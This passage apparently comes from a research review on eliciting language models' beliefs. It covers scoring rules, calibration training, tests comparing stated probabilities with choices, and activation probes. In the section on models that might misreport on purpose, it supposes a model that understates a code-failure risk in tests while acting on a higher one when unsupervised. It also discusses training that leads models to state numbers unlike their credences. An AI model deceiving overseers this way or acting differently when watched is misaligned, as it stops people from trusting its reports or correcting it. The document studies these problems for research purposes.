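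Danz and colleagues point out that misreporting barely lowers the chance of winning. Someone who believes 80% but states 70% reduces their overall chance only from 84% to 83%, while their chance if the less likely event occurs rises from 36% to 51%. A calculator that worked out the overall chance removed the pull towards 50%, but false reports remained common. So a score can be proper in theory and still work badly when people see its details. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes a later comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in which carefully designed payments did not always produce better data than simply asking.

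Simply asking people how confident they are doesn't remove the effect of risk attitudes either. In *How do risk attitudes affect measured confidence?*, Murad, Sefton and Starmer (2016) had people guess which of two cities was larger. One group chose between a £10 bet on their answer and various guaranteed amounts, and their choices implied too little confidence. Correcting for each person's attitude to risk reduced but did not eliminate this underconfidence. Another group reported their confidence without being paid for accuracy, and those more willing to take risks reported higher confidence. Risk attitudes may therefore affect confidence itself as well as how people respond to payments.

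### What could correspond to risk aversion in a model

During training, a score changes the model's parameters, whether or not the model represents the score. Describing a Brier score in a prompt changes no parameters, so it can affect the answer only if earlier training has taught the model to respond to such descriptions. Experiments that announce a score in the prompt test whether the model has learned to do this. The frontier models that kept guessing after Kalai and colleagues explained the penalty for errors show that the response can be weak. Danz and colleagues' results are closer to the prompt case than to training, because their participants also had to work out from a description what to report.

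In training, the equivalent of risk aversion would be anything that steers the process toward something other than the highest expected score, whether or not the model dislikes risk. One possible source is a step in Group Relative Policy Optimization, the training method RLCR builds on. In its standard form, the method samples several responses to a question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards.

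Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores can undo a proper score when all the responses are forecasts of the same event. Suppose the event has a 70% chance, and the model's two sampled forecasts are 65% and 75%. The higher forecast scores better by 0.06 if the event happens, and the lower one scores better by 0.14 if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these differences are equal (0.7 × 0.06 = 0.3 × 0.14), so on average training pushes the forecast neither up nor down. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two differences the same size. Training then pushes the forecast up 70% of the time and down equally hard only 30% of the time, which drives it towards 100%.

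Tan and colleagues left out this division. Its effect is harder to predict on exam questions, because some sampled answers may be right and others wrong. But the example shows that a developer can choose a proper score and still train the model towards overconfidence.

Other rewards are probably a bigger concern. Under RLCR, a report that is 10 percentage points off lowers the reward by only 0.01 on average, so a small incentive from another reward, such as the bonus for sounding sure described earlier, could outweigh that loss. The experiments in *Beyond Binary Rewards* started from a base model and ended with the calibration reward, so they don't show whether its effect would persist after the further training on human preferences that a commercial assistant may receive.

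### Accurate reports without sincere ones

The other main objection would apply even if training maximised the score perfectly. The usual argument for proper scoring rules assumes a forecaster calculates its expected score from its own credence. In RLCR, the actual answers determine the score, so the $c$ in the formula is the answer's real chance of being correct. The reward is highest when the model states $c$, whatever its credence.

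The stated probability can differ from the belief when the model is sincerely wrong about how reliable its answers are. Suppose a model has a credence of 90% in its answers about obscure films, but only 60% of them are correct. RLCR rewards it most for stating 60%. The model could learn to do this by becoming less sure of its answers, or by keeping its credence of 90% and writing "60%" whenever a question is about an obscure film. Both earn the same reward. In the second case, training meant to reward honesty has taught the model to understate its credence by 30 percentage points.

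*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports a comparison that makes the second possibility more plausible. The researchers trained a separate copy of the base model to read the ordinarily trained model's solutions and predict whether they were correct. The separate model's calibration error on HotpotQA was 7 points, compared with 3 for RLCR. On maths both had an error of 10 points, and the separate model was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. It had access only to the first model's written solutions, not its credences, and had learned from outcomes which solutions tend to be right. A model trained with RLCR could learn to judge its own answers in the same way, as if another model had written them.

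Results on unfamiliar questions give some evidence against this. When the versions trained on HotpotQA answered questions from other datasets, RLCR's confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the separate model. The paper suggests that a model assessing its own answers may benefit from the internal information it used to produce them. That would make the stated number more like a report of something inside the model. But the paper also offers two other explanations, that the model reasons about its uncertainty in writing and that its confidence has to keep adapting as accuracy improves during training. It doesn't separate the effects of the three.

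### What forecasting accuracy shows

Forecasting questions avoid one weakness of exam questions, because no model can have seen the answers in training. AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie between bots and professional forecasters. There is a similar conclusion in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which uses a separate benchmark to compare AI systems with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

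These results show that the stated probabilities contain much information about the world, which is all that many users need. They also limit how large an uncorrected reward shift could be, because a system with accurate credences would score badly if its training inflated every report by 20 percentage points.

Accuracy is weaker evidence that the reports match the credences, because a system could have inaccurate credences and a correction that offsets them. Such an offset would be very unlikely across hundreds of unrelated questions if nothing had trained the system to produce it. But training on the outcomes of past forecasts would produce it, so the inference depends on how developers built the system. Bots also often combine several forecasts into one. The final number may then be an average that no single run of the model stated, and it is unclear whose credence it would be.

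### Whether anything is left for a hidden belief to explain

A defender of the view can reply that this distinction between an accurate report and a true credence may have no practical content. Suppose the model that states 60% for its answers about obscure films also checks those answers as often as a 60% chance would justify, declines bets that are worth taking only at a higher probability, and warns users accordingly. Then 60% explains both its success rate and its behaviour, and claiming that it "really" has a credence of 90% adds no further predictions. People's beliefs are often attributed on similar grounds. Nobody insists that a weather forecaster might secretly be certain of rain when everything she says and does fits a 60% chance.

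Reading RLCR as a collection of quizzes strengthens this reply. A number scored this way already represents a series of choices about when to answer and when to abstain. If the model made the same choices when given the quizzes one at a time, its stated probability would summarize its dispositions to act, which is close to what many decision theorists mean by a credence.

But RLCR never tests those choices. It infers from the stated number what the model would have done in each quiz, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the model later acts accordingly. A model could learn to write "60%" as its confidence in an answer and then, as an agent, delete a file based on the same answer without checking it. The reply therefore works only for models whose actions have been compared with their reports. Where the two disagree, the stated number may fit the outcomes without guiding the model's behaviour.

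## The view that belief is what explains a model's choices

A model's stated probability may not guide what it does, so one response is to infer its beliefs from its choices instead. On this view, a model's credence is the degree of belief that best explains how it acts. Stating a probability is also an act, and the stated probability counts as a report of the credence only if it fits the rest of the model's behaviour.

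### Reading a credence from choices

In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey argued that bets can measure the strength of a belief, because it shows in how far someone will act on the belief. Since bets also depend on what people value, he proposed starting with an event that the person doesn't care about for its own sake, using bets on it to learn how much they value various prizes, and then using those prizes to measure their other beliefs. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they had a definite probability for every event and maximized expected utility. These probabilities are unique only if a prize is worth the same whatever happens, an assumption that fails for investors in a crash.

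Today's interpretationists don't require perfect consistency. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* quotes a version of the view by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, in which a system believes or wants something exactly when treating the system as a rational agent with that belief or desire predicts its behaviour well enough. The definition doesn't mention brains or consciousness, so a language model could meet it.

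If the stakes are known, a few choices are enough to locate a credence. Suppose a bet wins $r$ points if an event happens and loses one point if it doesn't. A bettor with credence $q$ expects to gain

$$rq - (1-q),$$

which is above zero only when $q$ is greater than $1/(1+r)$. An experimenter can offer the bet at different odds and note where the bettor switches from declining to accepting.

The same arithmetic applies to a doctor who thinks missing an illness is $r$ times as bad as a false alarm, and to someone who follows an instruction to act above a certain probability. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* uses all three versions, with the four sets of matching stakes in the table.

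| Bet: points won if the event happens (1 lost if not) | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Act if the probability is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times | 33.3% |
| 4 | 4 times | 20% |
| 9 | 9 times | 10% |
| 19 | 19 times | 5% |

A rational model that chooses only by the average result should make the same choice in all three versions of each row. If its credence is 15%, it should act in the bottom two rows but not the top two. An observer could conclude from those choices alone that its credence is between 10% and 20%.

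### Testing stated probabilities against diagnoses

Nobody knows a model's stakes for certain, so tests that don't assume particular stakes are useful. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* derives two conditions that stated probabilities must meet if they are the beliefs behind a model's choices. The conditions apply to any agent that tends to choose what is better by its own standards, even if it chooses partly at random.

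The first condition is that an observer who knows the stated probability should learn nothing more about the outcome from the model's action. Suppose a model states a 30% probability of illness for each of 100 patients and diagnoses illness in 40 of them. Of those 40, 20 are ill, compared with 10 of the other 60. The stated probability is calibrated, since 30 of the 100 patients are ill. But the illness rate is 50% among the patients the model diagnosed as ill and about 17% among the rest, so the diagnoses must draw on information that the stated 30% leaves out.

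This reasoning requires that the model's preferences depend only on the diagnosis and the illness. Otherwise an observer could explain any behaviour as a preference. If a model diagnosed everyone over 70, for example, the observer could say that it liked diagnosing older people. The researchers therefore treat whatever helps the model's choices track illness as part of its belief.

The second condition is that, as the stated probability of illness rises, the model should shift only towards actions that are better if the patient is ill, never away from them.

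The experiment covered four medical questions: whether a patient had structural heart disease, diabetes or a fever, and whether a crying infant had colic. The researchers tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with both high and minimal reasoning, on 200 cases per question with five repetitions. In one conversation, a model stated the probability of the condition. In a separate conversation, it received the same description and diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

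All 16 pairs of model and question failed the first test. Adding the model's action to its stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting the true condition by an average of 15% for Llama, but by only about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek. The reduction was largest for heart disease, at 16%, and smallest for fever, at 2%.

Results on the second test were better. In nine of the 16 pairs, choices moved strictly in step with the stated probability. In six more, the results were consistent with choices never moving the wrong way. Only Llama's choices on the fever question clearly did.

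The models could have failed the first test without hiding anything. When the researchers repeated the same question, the stated probabilities typically varied by about 10 percentage points. If a model has a stable credence but states it with random error, a choice based on that credence will contain some information that the stated probability has lost.

The researchers also checked whether the stated probabilities changed when the prompt told the model it would be scored by squared error, which is a proper score. For both versions of GPT-5 and for DeepSeek, the probabilities differed from those under the standard prompt by 7 to 11 points, about as much as they varied anyway. For Llama, they differed by 22 points. The stronger models may have been stable because they were already stating their credences, or because they don't respond to scores that a prompt merely announces.

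Another check tested whether the models' probabilities were coherent. A model's probability of heart disease before a further measurement should equal the average of the probabilities it would give after each possible result, weighted by how likely it thinks each result is. The models usually violated this rule by much more than an ordinary statistical predictor did, and those that did well on the tests of action did not necessarily do well on this one. A number can therefore predict a model's choices well without belonging to a coherent set of probabilities.

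### One number behind sixteen answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* deals with the noise by treating every answer, including the stated probability, as an imperfect sign of one hidden number. Nine models decided whether to screen patients for kidney disease, identified the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and predicted the results of social science experiments. Each model gave 16 answers per case, for 500 cases per task. Three were judgments of likelihood, one of them a numerical probability. The other 13 were decisions, 12 of which used the bets, costs and thresholds in the table.

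Successful prediction would prove little if the method were too flexible, because a single number with enough decimal places can encode any set of answers. The researchers therefore required the model's probability of acting to rise with the hidden number along a standard S-shaped curve, with only two adjustable parameters for each decision.

The researchers then estimated the hidden number from the three judgments and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also estimated it from the decisions to predict the judgments. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time and explained 60% to 90% of the variance. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more complicated curves made almost no difference. The method also worked when they fitted it to two kinds of prompt, or two tasks, and tested it on the third. Weaker models did much worse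 on these tests.

The hidden number also came closer to passing the first test from the medical experiment. Once the researchers accounted for this number, the decisions of highly capable models contained very little additional information about the true outcome. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the comparison suggests that noise in single answers caused part of the earlier failure. It also fits the finding that, for the best models, one stated probability keeps over 90% of the hidden number's predictive power.

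This approach can explain answers that look contradictory. Suppose a model states 60% for an event but turns down a bet on it that would win two points or lose one, which is worth taking at any credence above 33%. The model may have no stable belief, or it may have one and convert it into bets on a different scale. The study found the second pattern in several weaker models. Their decisions all rose and fell with the same hidden number, but the probability at which they acted was often higher when the prompt described the action as a bet. The researchers note that some of this could be risk aversion. These differences largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they show in detail.

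### Bets that contradict stated probabilities

Earlier experiments found much less agreement. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (2025), Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about open questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. They measured each model's confidence from its stated probabilities and from its token probabilities. Then they showed the model the market's probability and asked it to bet a limited sum, telling it to maximize either its expected winnings or the expected logarithm of its wealth.

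Each goal has an exact solution. Suppose a model's credence is 70% and the market's probability is 50%. To maximize expected winnings, it should bet everything on the event. To maximize the logarithm of its wealth, it should bet a fraction

$$\frac{0.7-0.5}{1-0.5},$$

or 40% of its money. Under the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the best bet for their own measured confidence than if they had never bet at all.

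Much of that could be poor arithmetic, although most models could bet correctly on a simple coin toss. Pal and colleagues therefore also checked which side each model chose. Each model bet at most 79% of the time on the side its confidence favoured, and the GPT models often bet against it in a majority of cases. Yet each model mostly chose the same sides under both goals, with a correlation of about 85% to 90%, so the bets weren't random.

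This result is harder to interpret because the models were shown the market's probability. A sensible forecaster who gives 70% and then learns that the market's probability is 50% should probably move towards 50%. That would explain a smaller bet, or none, but not a bet on the wrong side, because a forecaster anywhere between the two figures would still bet on the event. The models are also older than those that did best in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, where coherence rose with general ability.

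Bets can be informative even when they don't translate into probabilities. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had three models predict whether other models would answer maths and logic questions correctly, and bet between 1 and 100,000 fictional coins on each prediction at even odds. Of the 170 bets of 40,000 coins or more, 168 were right, compared with 74% of bets of 1,000 coins or fewer. The size of a bet was therefore a good guide to which predictions were more likely to be right, but an observer can't infer a particular credence from it without knowing how the model trades risk against reward and how it spreads its coins over the 150 predictions in a round.

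The word "revealed" can also mislead. Economists use "revealed beliefs" to mean the beliefs that explain choices. *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) uses "revealed belief" to mean the token probabilities a model gives for completing a sentence such as "The die lands on face". Models that stated a probability of one in six for each face still strongly favoured "1" as the completion. Because completing the sentence involves no stakes or decision, this is evidence about the models' text predictions, not about beliefs in Ramsey's sense.

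### Comparing stated probabilities with switch points

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct recent comparison between models' stated probabilities and their choices in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave models a table of past cases and asked for the probability of an outcome in a new one. In separate conversations, they asked for a decision under nine pairs of costs, which made acting worthwhile when the probability was above 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. If a model acts at every threshold up to 60% and at none from 70% upwards, its choices imply a credence between 60% and 70%.

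This method gives a credence only if the model switches once. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning always did. Without reasoning, it did so in 82% to 90% of cases, depending on how complicated the table was. Qwen 3.6 without reasoning did so in 71% of cases on the simplest tables and 45% on the hardest. When GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash used reasoning and switched once, the switch was close to the stated probability.

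A further experiment with GPT-5.5 helps to explain the failures. Sun and colleagues gave the model its own stated probability without the table and asked only for the decision. With reasoning, its choice matched the probability every time. Without reasoning, the match was 88%, no better than when it had to work from the table in a separate conversation. So the model without reasoning probably had trouble applying the costs, and an observer who took its switch points at face value would have mistaken poor arithmetic for a different belief. (The researchers add that the model may not have fully accepted the number it was given.)

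The same study shows that training can change stated probabilities and choices separately. Sun and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to forecast severe hail and measured losses as a percentage of the largest possible loss. Rewarding accurate probabilities cut the loss due to inaccurate probabilities by 12.5 points, but the total loss from decisions, which the researchers asked for in a separate conversation, fell by only 2.4 points. Rewarding good decisions instead cut the loss from decisions by 18.4 points and the loss due to inaccurate probabilities by only 2.0.

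They also tried rewarding the model for choosing in line with a probability it had just stated. This reduced how often its separately measured choices and probabilities agreed by 33 percentage points on the hail task, but increased it by 16 points on a task with tables of past cases. The hail model seems to have learned to follow a stated number rather than to use one belief for both purposes. For an interpretationist, the model trained only on decisions is the clearest case of a stated probability that no longer reflects the credence. Such a model's choices are better evidence of what it will do than the probabilities it states.

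### A distortion that choices do not expose

Close agreement between stated probabilities and choices doesn't establish how large the credence is. Suppose training has led a model to double the odds of every probability it states, so that it states a credence of 10% as 18% and one of 33% as 50%. The distorted numbers pass both of the tests in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* whenever the true credences would. An observer can work out the credence from the stated number, so the model's actions add the same information to either. Doubling the odds also keeps the patients in the same order of risk, so choices that consistently rise or fall with the credence do the same with the stated number.

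For yes-or-no questions, the tests cannot catch a distortion that always turns a higher credence into a higher stated probability. They can catch only distortions that lose information or change the order. An example is the bonus for sounding sure that makes the model state every credence above 75% as 100%. The model's choices might still distinguish cases to which it gives the same stated probability.

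*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* doesn't solve this problem, because it defines the hidden number so that the stated probability matches it on average. If training inflates the stated probabilities, the hidden number is inflated with them. This distorts the point at which the model seems to switch. A model that switches at a credence of 33%, as the instructions require, but doubles its stated odds will seem to switch at 50%.

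If a model is told that a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, and it then switches its choice at a stated probability of 50%, there are several possible explanations.

| What the model does to the odds it states | Credence at which it acts | Cost it gives a miss, relative to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| States them honestly | 50% | The same |
| Doubles them | 33% | 2 times |
| Quadruples them | 20% | 4 times |

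The model adopts the costs in the prompt only in the middle row. The choices are identical in all three rows, so picking the middle one means assuming that the model followed the prompt.

Changing the stakes doesn't remove the ambiguity. If the prompt now says that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the model that doubles its odds should act at a credence of 20%, which it states as 33%. An honest model that gives misses half the weight the prompt asks for would switch at the same stated probabilities, 50% in the first case and 33% in the second. Varying the stakes shows whether a model responds to them at all, but it can't show whether the model exaggerates the odds by a constant factor or underweights misses by one.

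When the switch points match the instructions, as they nearly do for GPT-5.6 Terra, neither error can be large unless the two cancel out. But the prompts asked for written reasoning before the decision, so a model could have written down a probability and then applied the rule to it. If training had inflated that probability as well, the switch points would still match.

An interpretationist can reply that if a number guides the model's choice, that number is the model's belief, however the model arrived at it. This is a fair answer for decisions where the model writes a probability first, but it doesn't cover decisions the same model makes as an agent without writing one. An interpretationist can also reply that when two combinations of belief and value explain all of a model's behaviour equally well, there is no further fact about which one the model has. This position is consistent, but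 accepting it means giving up on recovering a definite credence in such cases.

### Whether models adopt the stakes in a prompt

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied how far models can be trusted to adopt stated costs, using the same four models and medical questions as the earlier tests. They took the stated probabilities as the models' beliefs and calculated which costs for misses, false alarms and undecided cases would best explain the diagnoses. Then they put specific costs in the prompt and repeated the calculation.

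The implied costs usually moved towards the ones in the prompt but often didn't match them. GPT-5 with high reasoning came close most often, but its costs moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. With minimal reasoning, they moved the wrong way in 25% of settings, and the most common error was moving too little. Llama's costs tended to move too far. The models also described their own priorities poorly. When Yamin and colleagues asked them what costs they used, the stated costs predicted only 24% to 58% of their diagnoses, while the costs calculated from their behaviour predicted 61% to 82%.

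Supplying a probability in the prompt was meant to change only the models' beliefs, but it also changed their apparent values, the other half of the explanation for their choices. Without a supplied probability, the models left so many cases undecided that the penalty for doing so seemed close to zero. With one, they made more diagnoses, as if the penalty had become large.

These results depend on the assumption in question, because a constant exaggeration in the stated probabilities would look like a mistake about costs. Yamin and colleagues checked that random errors in the stated probabilities hardly affected their estimates, but a constant shift wouldn't average out as random errors do. But a constant shift can't explain why the same model overshoots in one setting and moves the wrong way in another, so at least part of the problem must be in how the models handle the costs. *Jointly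 Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that models playing assigned characters followed their broad priorities more reliably than the exact weights between them.

### Matching an event against a known chance

One way to depend less on stated costs is to offer the same prize on both sides of a choice. The economist Edi Karni described a version of this method in 2009. A person states a probability $p$ for an event, and the experimenter then draws a number $x$ at random between 0 and 1. If $x$ is below $p$, the person wins a prize if the event happens. Otherwise they get a lottery ticket that wins the same prize with probability $x$. For someone with credence $q$, the overall chance of winning is

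$$pq + \frac{1-p^2}{2} = \frac{1+q^2}{2} - \frac{(p-q)^2}{2},$$

which is highest when $p = q$. With a credence of 80%, stating 80% gives an 82% chance of the prize, and stating 60% gives 80%.

Neither the size of the prize nor the person's attitude to risk affects the result, as with the binarized scoring rule. With a language model, researchers would not have to trust that it had adopted a particular ratio of costs. The experimenter would also set the scale, by choosing the chance that the model compares with its credence. Instead of asking the model to state a number, a researcher could vary the lottery's chance of winning until the model switches its choice, as with the crash bet described earlier.

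The method doesn't correct for a prize being worth more when the event happens, a problem called state-dependent utility. For example, a model trained to avoid missing illnesses might treat the bet on kidney disease as the careful option and choose it too often.

Written reasoning is a problem here too, because a model that first writes "about 18%" and then compares this with a 20% lottery is choosing based on its stated number, including any distortion in it. Asking for an immediate choice avoids this, but GPT-5.5 without reasoning misapplied simple costs about one time in eight even when it was given the probability. The experiments described above used costs, thresholds and bets with stated payoffs rather than matched lotteries, so they don't show how well models would handle such a comparison.

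### Models that might misreport on purpose

All of these methods assume that a model chooses in a test much as it would elsewhere. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* proves that its two conditions are all an observer can check from stated probabilities, actions and outcomes without assuming anything about the model's goals. A model that meets both conditions behaves exactly like some nearly rational agent that sincerely holds the stated beliefs. The researchers say that meeting them is closer to failing to disprove a report than to proving it, and they warn that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass.

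Suppose a model in a test states that a piece of code has a 5% chance of failing, and all its choices there are consistent with that estimate. When it later works unsupervised, it takes precautions that would make sense only if the chance were 30%. On the interpretationist view, the model's credence is the one that best explains its actions in both settings. That credence is probably 30%, and the model probably has some reason to understate the risk. An overseer who has only the test results would conclude that the model's credence is 5%.

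## The view that belief is an internal state to be read from activations

If a model might behave one way in a test and another way elsewhere, its statements and choices may never reveal what it believes. Researchers who have the model's parameters can instead examine its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. On this view, the activations encode the model's credence, among other quantities, and a researcher can read it directly from them.

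*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) argues for this approach by comparing models with people. Economists elicit a person's beliefs by paying for good forecasts or winning bets. A researcher can promise a model the same payments, but the model can't receive them, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. But the researcher can record every activation exactly, change one and run the model again, and clear its memory between questions, which is more access than anyone has to a human mind.

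Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. That argument is weaker now that models act as agents, but being able to look inside them is still an advantage.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for judging whether a pattern in a model's activations is a belief. A pattern can meet these standards to varying degrees.

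Accuracy requires the pattern to be mostly right about things the model should know, such as whether Paris is in France. This requirement rules out signals unrelated to truth, which couldn't help explain why the model performs well. But researchers can check accuracy only on settled questions, where other properties coincide with truth. On a list of well-known facts, they can't distinguish a signal for "true" from one for "easy to verify online" or "believed by most Westerners".

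Coherence requires the signal to obey the rules of probability and to stay consistent when a claim is reworded. A signal is incoherent if it is high for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and low for "the dog is to the left of the cup".

Uniformity requires a single method of reading beliefs from activations to work across subjects. This rules out a signal that marks truth in statements about cities but not in statements about numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. A model that tracked truth differently in each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but known answers about cities would not help us find out what it believed about other subjects.

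The standard of use requires the model to rely on the pattern when it produces its output, which rules out information that is present in the activations but has no effect on the output. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* describes its tests of choices as a way to apply this standard from outside the model.

### Probes trained on known answers

The usual tool for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier separate from the model. To train one, a researcher runs many statements through the model, records the activations $h$ at the last token of each, and labels each statement true or false. Logistic regression then finds the weights $\theta$ and constant $b$ for which

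$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta\cdot h+b)}}$$

best predicts the labels, as measured by log loss. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the further a statement lies along it, the higher the probability $p$ that the probe gives it.

Early probes did well on statements like those in their training data and badly on others. Herrmann and Levinstein describe their earlier test of probes that Azaria and Mitchell published in 2023. The original data contained sentences such as "Penguins can fly" but none such as "Penguins cannot fly". The probes failed the coherence standard because, on a set of common facts, adding negated sentences cut their accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences.

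Later work also found failures of uniformity. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on each of seven datasets to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. Probes transferred between sets of general-knowledge questions, but mostly not between general knowledge, biology and maths. A probe trained on six of the datasets still did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that dataset.

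Azizian and colleagues call the directions for most pairs of tasks nearly orthogonal because their cosine similarity was below 0.5. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have a similarity close to 0, so 0.5 is a loose threshold. The failures to transfer are stronger evidence against uniformity than the angles are.

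In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) treat a probe's output as a full set of credences. They trained probes on 12 models to label statements true, false or neither. They also probed conditional statements of the form "Given x, P", and measured how much the resulting probabilities had to be adjusted to obey a three-valued version of probability theory. The median adjustment was small, ranging from 0.015 to 0.062 depending on the subject.

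Some of this apparently strong evidence of coherence may come from the training labels. Dies and colleagues labelled the conditional statements using the same three-valued logic, so a probe that reproduced its labels perfectly would be perfectly coherent whatever the model believed. Their behavioural result is more informative. For each belief, they measured how many of the other statements the model didn't reject would leave that belief intact. In 83% of combinations of model and subject, beliefs that survived fewer of these statements shifted more when a user challenged the model than other beliefs with similar probabilities.

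### A search without labels

Methods that use labels to find out what a model believes are hard to apply to questions whose answers people don't know. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search, a method meant to work without labels. The method is now mainly of historical interest, but it prompted an objection that still applies.

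The method turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". It subtracts the average activations of each group, so that the words "Yes" and "No" don't themselves separate the texts. It then looks for a probe whose probabilities for the two texts, $p^+$ and $p^-$, minimise

$$\left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could satisfy that term alone by answering 50% to everything, so the second term gets smaller as the lower of the two probabilities approaches zero. A pair at 50% and 50% has a loss of 0.25, a pair at 70% and 30% has a loss of 0.09, and a pair at 100% and 0% has a loss of 0.

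Across five models and ten datasets, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own token probabilities and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also showed models a series of wrong answers before each question. This badly misled only one model, whose accuracy from token probabilities fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy stayed above 80%. The method seemed to find knowledge in the model even when the output was wrong.

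*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the loss can't distinguish truth from any other property that divides the questions into two groups, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. For any such property, a probe that gives "Yes" 100% and "No" 0% for one group, and the reverse for the other, has a loss of exactly zero. Which property the search finds therefore depends on what is most prominent in the activations.

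Their experiments confirmed this. When they randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of movie reviews, many of the probes learned to detect the added word, and their accuracy at classifying the reviews as positive or negative fell to chance. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned to detect Alice's opinion. The researchers expect similar methods to have the same trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

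The method is also flawed for recovering credences because its second term penalises every probability except 0% and 100%. A probe that correctly gave a credence of 70% would score worse than one that gave 100%.

### Whether hedging is separate from the likelihood of being right

More recent studies look for two internal quantities, one that controls how confident a model sounds and another that predicts whether it is right. If these quantities are distinct, a reward for sounding confident could change the first without changing the second.

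In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rate how much three other models hedged their answers. They subtracted the average activations for unhedged answers from the average for heavily hedged ones and took the difference as a "hedging" direction. Directions from three sets of trivia questions were closely aligned, and adding a hedging direction to the activations made the models hedge more. Hedging was loosely related to how much a model's repeated answers disagreed in meaning, with an average correlation of 0.34 for Llama 3.1 and 0.28 for Mistral.

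In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) compared the directions in a model's activations for stated confidence and for accuracy. They asked models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to solve problems without mentioning confidence, and separately to rate their confidence without solving the problems. One probe predicted how often the model got each problem right over 50 attempts and explained 55% of the variance on new problems. Another predicted the stated confidence and explained 85%. The cosine similarity of the two directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer of the model they examined.

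Perpendicular directions can still carry related information. If every town on a map lay along a road running north-east, a town's distance north would determine its distance east. So the angle shows that the models encode the two quantities differently, but the evidence that the quantities themselves diverge comes from the models' poor calibration.

The relation between the two directions also depended on the prompt. When Miao and Ungar asked for only a rating and compared average activations for high and low values, the directions had a similarity of up to +0.26. When they asked for a rating and a solution in one response, the similarity fell as low as −0.63.

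*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests that stated confidence may track whether a model would give its answer to a user more than whether the answer is right. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence separated the answers a model would give from those it would withhold better than it separated right answers from wrong ones. The chance of ranking a pair of answers correctly was on average 16 percentage points higher for the first distinction. Token probabilities showed almost no such gap.

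Gemma 4's decision to give or withhold an answer was largely predictable before the model had any indication that it would have to make one. In 94% of pairs, a probe on activations recorded just after the answer ranked an answer the model would later give above one it would withhold. A probe for correctness ranked a right answer above a wrong one in only 66% of pairs, and the two probes' directions were almost exactly perpendicular.

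Kumaran concludes that a model's stated confidence reflects its readiness to commit more than its estimate of being right. But a model that was sincerely wrong about its own reliability could produce much the same pattern, since its credence would predict its decisions better than it predicted the truth. Kumaran tried to exclude this possibility by removing from stated confidence whatever it shared with token probabilities. The remainder still predicted the decision (64% in the median case) but not correctness (49%). This rules out a hidden, accurate estimate as the source of the remainder, but the source could still be a mistaken estimate.

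In Gemma 4, the signal most closely tied to the model's behavior was a poor guide to the truth, and the signal for truth didn't indicate behavior well. This is hard to reconcile with Herrmann and Levinstein's view that a belief should meet their standards together.

### Changing one and watching the other

Researchers can test whether two internal quantities are independent by steering, or adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. If hedging and credence are separate, steering hedging should not change credence.

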